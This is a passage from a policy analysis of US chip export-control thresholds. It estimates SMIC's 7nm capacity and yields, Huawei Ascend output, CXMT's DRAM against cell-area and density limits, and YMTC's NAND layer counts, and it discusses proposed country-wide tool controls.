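SMIC does not publish its 7nm-class capacity, and outside estimates differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. CSIS's sources gave a target of 50,000 for the end of 2025. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that China as a whole was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably a month, and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. The figures may differ partly because Nikkei's sources counted output while the others counted installed or planned capacity.

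Yield is even less certain. CSIS gave 20 per cent for fully working chips, and Tom's Hardware relays a similar figure from Bloomberg for the largest dies that SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips. But a process has no single yield, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one. In the simplest model,

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Each of the two logic dies in Huawei's 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, measures about 665 mm². A 20 per cent yield at that size implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, the yield would be 38 per cent for a 400 mm² die and 71 per cent for a 140 mm² phone chip, the size of the Kirin 9030. A fab with low yields on large AI chips can therefore still have a reasonable business in phone chips.

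According to the research group Epoch AI, Huawei shrank the dies in its 2026 model, the Ascend 950, to about 400 mm², probably to improve yield. Based on the figures above, a wafer would hold about 54 good dies of that size instead of 16 of the larger one, or twice the area of working silicon.

Patel et al. and Epoch AI both put the 2025 total at about 800,000 Ascend chips, far more than the 200,000 in some reports. That total is a poor guide to SMIC's output, because Huawei was still using up a stock of more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that it had obtained from TSMC in violation of the export rules.

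The estimates diverge for 2026. Patel and colleagues expected output to fall to around 300,000, since foreign high-bandwidth memory was running out and China's own supply was small. Epoch AI estimated 1.5 million, based on the memory available from each source. Half of those are a version without high-bandwidth memory, a design Patel's group had thought unsuitable for leading AI models. Another 430,000 use stockpiled or smuggled memory. Even so, Epoch AI puts the total at under 4 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, will ship that year, with an upper estimate of 6 per cent.

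Both groups regard memory as the bottleneck. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, name SMIC's wafers as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Whether logic or memory holds China back depends a good deal on which estimate of SMIC's capacity is right. A million 910C chips need two million good dies. At 16 good dies per wafer, that is 125,000 wafers a year, or about 10,400 a month, before any packaging losses. This is less than a quarter of SMIC's capacity if it can process 45,000 wafers a month, but more than half if the true figure is below 20,000, and phone chips and other AI designers also need wafers.

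A second foundry may soon add to the supply. In March, Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Huali, the contract chipmaking arm of Hua Hong Group, was preparing a 7 nm process. The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing* adds that Huawei was collaborating with Huali, which planned to make a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong on government orders. In August, however, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7nm-class foundry. Huali's line seems to exist, though its output is small, but the evidence for it comes from unnamed sources, whereas laboratories have measured SMIC's chips.

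### Has the threshold failed?

Many in Washington think the controls have failed. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called them "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that Beijing bypasses through front companies (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). SMIC's record seems to support this view, since it now makes chips three named generations past 14 nm. The purchases by SiEn and Pensun are close to what Ricketts describes.

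The dates weaken the criticism somewhat. SMIC reached 7nm-class production before the rule existed, so the threshold could not have prevented it. 3DTested also attributes N+3 to equipment that SMIC bought before 2022, along with some domestic tools, and no threshold could undo those earlier purchases. But the criticism still applies to SMIC's progress from N+1 to N+3, which happened with the rule in force and, if CSIS's sources are right, with help from tools bought under the rule.

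Other analysts judge the controls by whether restricted fabs make fewer chips at a higher cost. In their view, the threshold identifies the fabs to which suppliers must not sell, and was never a ceiling on what SMIC's engineers could do. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that the limits on EUV made advanced chipmaking in China more expensive and complex without halting it. Patel and colleagues conclude that export controls have held down Chinese output.

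This is the better test, but the evidence that the threshold passes it is mixed. Epoch AI's 4 per cent reflects a shortage of memory and the weakness of each chip at least as much as a shortage of logic wafers, so the logic threshold explains only part of that figure. High costs also matter less when a government is willing to pay them. Ma reports that SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that its net profit rose 123 per cent. Those results cover all of SMIC's processes and do not show that N+3 makes money, but a company with results like these can afford a poor yield for years. Ahmad and Wagner themselves warn that Chinese chips can matter strategically without matching TSMC's, if they are good enough for phones, networks and running AI models.

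In an interview relayed by ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026), SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng argues that chips should be judged by whether the system delivers the required computing performance, whatever the process is called. By that measure, Xie puts Chinese logic chips at 7 nm and 5 nm levels. Huawei's strategy fits this argument because it makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its current system connects 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and Huawei plans to connect 8,192.

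Xie is right about the labels, but a system built from weaker chips needs more of them, so wafer output and yield still matter. Xie concedes that repeated patterning takes longer, costs much more and suits specialised batches better than high-volume consumer products. Epoch AI adds that Huawei's largest systems cannot give every chip full-speed access to every other, so their performance will depend heavily on software and the type of work, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge that performance.

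### Proposals to control the tools country-wide

If a supplier cannot tell what a building makes, one option is to restrict equipment sales regardless of what it makes. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended broader bans on immersion scanners, according to NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. The committee found that China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking equipment in 2024, 39 per cent of the main suppliers' revenue.

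The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) followed on 2 April 2026. The bill would have federal agencies identify "chokepoint" equipment and covered facilities within 60 days of enactment and every year thereafter. It would also have them press allied governments to adopt country-wide controls on the equipment. The sponsors' summary from Senate Democrats describes a ban on selling immersion scanners and cryogenic etching machines, which etch at very low temperatures, anywhere in a country of concern, whether for advanced or older chips. The bill would also restrict five Chinese chip firms by name, according to Tom's Hardware. Allies would have 150 days to adopt the controls before the United States extended its jurisdiction over their machines.

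Allies and US technology companies objected to the bill, and Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* describes a narrower version that kept the country-wide limit on immersion scanners but dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching. The Next Web reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill on 22 April, and a later TrendForce comparison still treated it as a proposal.

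For scanners, the change would base restrictions on the machine's measured performance instead of on who the customer is. SiEn and Pensun could not have avoided such a rule through their own claims. But it would also hit fabs that make only 28 nm chips, which BIS has so far tried not to restrict, and ASML would lose much of a market that provided a third of its sales in 2025. Every Chinese fab, including those with no interest in 7 nm, would also have a reason to buy a Chinese immersion scanner as soon as one works.

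## The memory thresholds: DRAM at CXMT and NAND at YMTC

SMIC's newest processes are far past the logic threshold by any measurement. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has worked much closer to the DRAM threshold, which was originally a half-pitch of 18 nm. One of its DDR5 chips has a half-pitch of 15, 21 or 24 nm, depending on which lines an analyst measures. BIS replaced the half-pitch test in December 2024 and revised the replacement about six weeks later. The NAND threshold has kept its 2022 wording.

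### A DRAM cell and its nanometres

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, and a transistor connects the capacitor to the rest of the chip. The cells form a grid. Wordlines run one way and switch on a row of transistors, while bitlines run the other way and carry the charge out to be read. Each cell takes up one wordline spacing by one bitline spacing:

cell area = wordline pitch × bitline pitch

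Engineers often express this area as a multiple of F², where F is the "feature size" in nanometres. In the classic compact layout, a cell measures 2F by 3F, or 6F², and F is the half-pitch of the more closely spaced set of lines.

Below 20 nm, DRAM makers mostly stopped giving a number and began calling their generations 1x, 1y and 1z. These labels show the order of the generations but not their half-pitch, and outsiders disagree about which generations at different companies are equivalent. A SemiWiki forum post matches the G4 process, which CXMT uses for DDR5 memory, to the 1z generation at Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Li, reporting for DIGITIMES, compares G4 to 1y, and calls CXMT's previous process 17 nm in one place and 18 nm in another. TechInsights has also published two figures for CXMT's first DDR4 chip. Its *CXMT CXDQ3A8AM-CG 2x nm 8 Gb DDR4 SDRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* gives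 a 22 nm design rule, whereas a presentation by its analyst Jeongdong Choe, Choe (2025), lists 23.8 nm. The cell areas they give are almost identical, at 0.0045 and 0.0044 square micrometres (µm²).

In Topic 33 of the October 2023 rule, a commenter complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had never given a method for telling whether a DRAM chip was at "18 nm half-pitch or less", and asked it to publish one. BIS agreed and replied that its new definition in § 772.1 specified the calculation. It later converted the 18 nm standard into a cell area and a density using parameters from IEEE's roadmap, which is also the source of its logic nodes.

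G4 supports the commenter's point. The SemiWiki post gives G4's pitches as 29.8 nm for the strips of silicon that hold the transistors, 41.7 nm for the wordlines and 47.9 nm for the bitlines. The half-pitches are therefore 14.9, 20.9 and 24.0 nm, and only the first is below 18 nm.

None of these is the 16 nm that TechInsights reports, because its analysts calculate F from the cell area. According to a TechInsights summary copied to a forum by tonyget, in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, CXMT uses a looser layout of 7.8F², as do the Taiwanese makers Nanya and Winbond. G4's cell covers 41.7 × 47.9 ≈ 1,997 nm², and

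F = √(1,997 ÷ 7.8) ≈ 16.0 nm

If an analyst assumed the classic 6F² layout instead, F would be 18.2 nm, just too large to be restricted under the old threshold.

### Two replacements in six weeks

Under the December 2024 test, a DRAM chip counted as advanced if its cell area was below 0.0019 µm² or its memory density was above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The test also had a criterion for through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect stacked dies.

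The cell-area figure restates the old limit for a 6F² layout:

6 × (18 nm)² = 1,944 nm² ≈ 0.00194 µm²

The density figure covers the whole die, which includes amplifiers, decoders and input-output circuits as well as memory cells. Cells of 0.0019 µm² would store about 0.526 gigabits per square millimetre if they filled the die (counting a gigabit as a billion bits), so a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre implies that they cover about 55 per cent of it.

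Choe's teardown figures show what happened when this test met real Chinese chips. The table treats each die on its own, outside any stack.

| CXMT process | Cell area (µm²) | Density (Gb/mm²) | F by TechInsights (nm) | Advanced in December 2024? | Advanced since January 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (DDR4) | 0.0044 | 0.101 | 23.8 | No | No |
| G3 (LPDDR4X) | 0.0025 | 0.179 | 18.0 | No | Yes |
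| G4 (DDR5) | 0.0020 | 0.239 | 16.0 | No | Yes |

The December rule, meant to tighten controls on Chinese chipmaking, set a DRAM limit that CXMT's best measured process did not meet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected it on 16 January 2025 in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS raised the cell-area limit to 0.0026 µm², lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, and clarified that the via criterion meant more than 3,000 vias per die. It said that the roadmap fit real chips poorly and that the December test had missed DRAM facilities relevant to high-bandwidth memory, but it did not name any company.

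The new cell-area limit of 0.0026 µm² is just above the cell size in CXMT's layout. At F = 18 nm, a 7.8F² cell covers 0.00253 µm². BIS didn't publish that calculation, but the close match suggests that the agency had looked at teardowns of chips like G3.

G3 also shows why the test needs more than one criterion. It meets the test on cell area alone. Its density is too low because cells cover only about 45 per cent of the die, whereas BIS's limits for cell area and density together imply 52 per cent.

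Cell area and density are much better tests for an outsider than half-pitch. A laboratory can measure cell area without choosing between three sets of lines, and it can calculate density from just the chip's capacity and die size. G4 stores 16 gigabits on 66.99 mm², a density of 0.239 gigabits per mm². A supplier who has not seen a finished chip still depends on what the fab discloses, as with logic chips.

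Stacks are harder to classify. In its December text, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined density as gigabytes divided by the footprint of the package or stack, but set the limit in gigabits, which are one-eighth the size. BIS fixed the units in January and added single dies to the definition, but kept the footprint method for stacks. Under that method, old dies can count as "advanced" once stacked. Choe lists G3 dies in an 8-gigabyte phone-memory device, which holds 64 gigabits. To stay within the 0.20 limit, the package would have to cover at least 320 mm², seven times the area of one die. Even four of CXMT's G1 dies, with 32 gigabits in total, would exceed the limit in any package smaller than 160 mm². BIS has not explained whether a fab that makes only such dies becomes a restricted facility when another company stacks them. The exclusion for packaging that leaves the technology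 level unchanged suggests that it does not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's February 2025 correction changed only the entry for AI processors and high-bandwidth memory. The DRAM figures from January were still in force in the bureau's *Definitions of Terms* on 11 August 2026.

The January rule also extended BIS's jurisdiction over certain foreign-made chipmaking tools to any facility in China that produces advanced logic or DRAM, whether or not its owner is on the Entity List. The extension does not cover NAND, so an unlisted DRAM fab past the threshold can lose foreign suppliers that an unlisted NAND fab keeps.

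### CXMT's phone memory and its AI memory

CXMT is close to the front of the industry in some products. China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026) reports that a flagship smartphone with CXMT chips is one of the first commercial uses of LPDDR6, the newest standard for phone memory. China Daily is a state newspaper, but this claim is easy to check because the phone is on sale. *China memory catch-up broadens* (Li, 2026) adds that CXMT now mass-produces DRAM with high-k materials, insulators that reduce leakage as components shrink. According to the earlier DIGITIMES report, the company had planned to start mass production of a 15 nm process in late 2026. With the same 7.8F² layout, a 15 nm cell would cover about 0.00176 µm², which is below even the December 2024 limit.

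Since December 2024, BIS has controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself, which is the likely bottleneck for Chinese AI chips. The Information reported in *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, by August 2026.

Small quantities may be all it can manage for now. ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026) relays a Reuters report from October that slightly more than 20 per cent of the output was usable. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, gives a range of 20 to 30 per cent and links the decision to go ahead anyway to China's memory shortage. A Hungarian summary of the Reuters report, HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), breaks the loss down into a yield of 30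 per cent in making the dies and 70 per cent in the later steps:

0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

If these figures are right, CXMT has to start about 38 dies for every working stack of eight, and most of the waste occurs before stacking. The summary also describes the product's performance as closer to that of HBM3, the previous type.

HardverFokusz.hu gives 3,000 vias per layer. The BIS criterion is *more than* 3,000, so a die with exactly 3,000 would not meet it. The site's figure is probably rounded, and it makes no legal difference. HBM3E stacks hold at least 24 gigabytes (192 gigabits), so a stack would need a footprint of at least 960 mm² to stay within the density limit.

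CXMT's DRAM thus meets the same legal definition whether it goes into a commercially available phone or into HBM stacks, four out of five of which fail. Cell area indicates fairly well how finely CXMT can print, but it poorly predicts how many AI processors CXMT can supply with memory.

### What a NAND layer count leaves out

NAND makers used to increase capacity by shrinking cells across the wafer. When that became too difficult, they began stacking them vertically. A fab deposits a tall stack of alternating films, etches narrow holes through them, and lines each hole with material that can trap charge. A memory cell forms wherever a hole passes through a conducting layer. Adding layers increases the number of cells per hole without requiring finer lithography, so the layer count depends much more on a fab's skill in deposition and deep etching than on the quality of its scanners.

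It is easy to check. Makers advertise layer counts, and a laboratory can slice a chip and count. But the layer count is only one of the factors that determine density:

bits per mm² ≈ layers × holes per mm² × bits per cell × share of the die covered by cells

Suppose two chips have the same hole spacing and coverage. One has 120 layers and stores four bits per cell, or 480 bits per hole. The other has 128 layers and stores three bits per cell, or 384 bits per hole. The first chip is 25 per cent denser, but only the second meets the threshold.

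Coverage depends on where the maker puts the control circuits. YMTC, China's leading NAND maker, builds memory cells and control circuits on separate wafers and bonds them together, a method it calls Xtacking. 권 (2026) explains in *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위* that this lets YMTC use the manufacturing process best suited to each wafer. It also saves space. If the control circuits would otherwise take up a quarter of the die, moving them to another wafer raises density by a third without adding a layer.

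BIS has never specified which layers count toward the NAND threshold. Its 2023 definition came with clarifications for logic and DRAM but none for NAND, and the August 2026 text still reads "128 layers or more". Some conducting layers in a NAND stack store no data, because they only select a column of cells or act as buffers at the ends. A chip with 120 storage layers and 10 of these other layers meets the threshold only if the other layers count. The ambiguity matters only for a fab whose chips have slightly fewer than 128 storage layers, and YMTC passed that stage years ago.

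Wafer bonding could cause a bigger problem later. If a company made two 100-layer memory wafers in one building and bonded them in another, it would have a 200-layer chip, although the first building had never made more than 100 layers. BIS would have to decide whether the bonding counts as production or packaging. Makers have a reason to look for such alternatives because, as 钛媒体's *3D NAND闪存，藏了三张底牌* reports, physical limits and rising costs make the conventional approach hard to sustain beyond 300 layers.

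The 128-layer threshold is also out of date, though it was reasonable in 2022. The commenter who objected in 2023 that such memory was on sale everywhere (Topic 38 of the October rule) also warned that American toolmakers would lose sales while memory makers in allied countries gained market share. BIS kept 128 layers as the line between commodity and sensitive memory, and elsewhere in the rule it mentioned data storage in advanced weapons. By 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix were upgrading their Chinese plants to make chips with as many as 286 layers, according to Radar Digital's *Samsung and SK Hynix upgrade factories in China as YMTC advances* (2026). BIS's own reasoning would support a higher threshold now that 128-layer chips are an old product.

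### YMTC after the Entity List

YMTC announced a 128-layer chip in 2020 and had a 232-layer one by 2022. BIS put the company on the Entity List in December 2022. The listing applies regardless of what YMTC makes in a particular building, so the layer threshold adds little for YMTC. The threshold matters more for unlisted firms, including any new company that tries to make NAND.

YMTC has kept growing during its nearly four years on the list. According to Counterpoint Research figures cited by 권, it had 16.5 per cent of world NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix and ahead of Japan's Kioxia and the American firm Micron. Its share of revenue rose from 9 to 14 per cent in the year to the first quarter. In August it applied for a stock-market listing in Shanghai to raise about 33 billion yuan for more capacity and research.

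YMTC's technology has kept up as well. In the August article, Li reports that YMTC produces a more advanced mix of layer counts than SK Hynix. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly agreed to license YMTC's patents on wafer bonding. *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) points out that a draft Chinese rule could block those deals by requiring Beijing's approval for exports of the bonding technology. YMTC's layer count does not show that it owns patents its larger rivals want.

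YMTC ranked only fifth by revenue in the second quarter, because it sells relatively few of the expensive drives used in data centres. Counterpoint expects servers to provide about 39 per cent of YMTC's revenue by 2028, up from almost nothing in 2024, though much of that forecast depends on whether YMTC can win customers outside China.

### The Korean fabs past the same lines

Some of the most advanced memory plants in China belong to South Korean companies. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel. These fabs meet the definition of advanced-node production, like those of YMTC and CXMT, but BIS reviews licence applications more favourably for fabs whose owners are from allied countries.

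For several years the Korean firms needed few individual licences because BIS had given their plants "validated end-user" status, a standing approval to receive specified items. BIS withdrew that status at the end of 2025 and moved the companies to annual licences, which leaves them less certain about what they can install from one year to the next.

Samsung and SK Hynix have responded by upgrading their existing Chinese lines while they can. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are increasing equipment spending on these lines through 2027, even though access to Western tools is becoming harder to predict.

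Washington has been much less willing to allow expansion. In October, ChinaTechNews' *World's most valuable memory chip maker to US* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, wanted a licence to install NAND equipment in unused space at Dalian. SK Hynix had made approval a condition of funding a new factory in the United States. According to *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026), the government was still withholding approval in early November, as a year-end deadline for American tax incentives approached. In December Solidigm gave up its option on land in Marcy, New York, where it had planned two NAND plants. *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026) quotes Chinese analysts who blame the export controls for cutting off money for American factories. The state-run Global Times has an obvious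 interest in that argument, but a spokesperson for New York's governor also blamed the administration.

There is a case for refusing new machines in Dalian, because they would add advanced memory capacity in China and a future US government could not easily get them back. But a rule that separates upgrading from expanding limits output less than it might seem to. A fab that moved from 128 to 286 layers would make about 2.2 times as many bits from the same number of wafers, all else equal.
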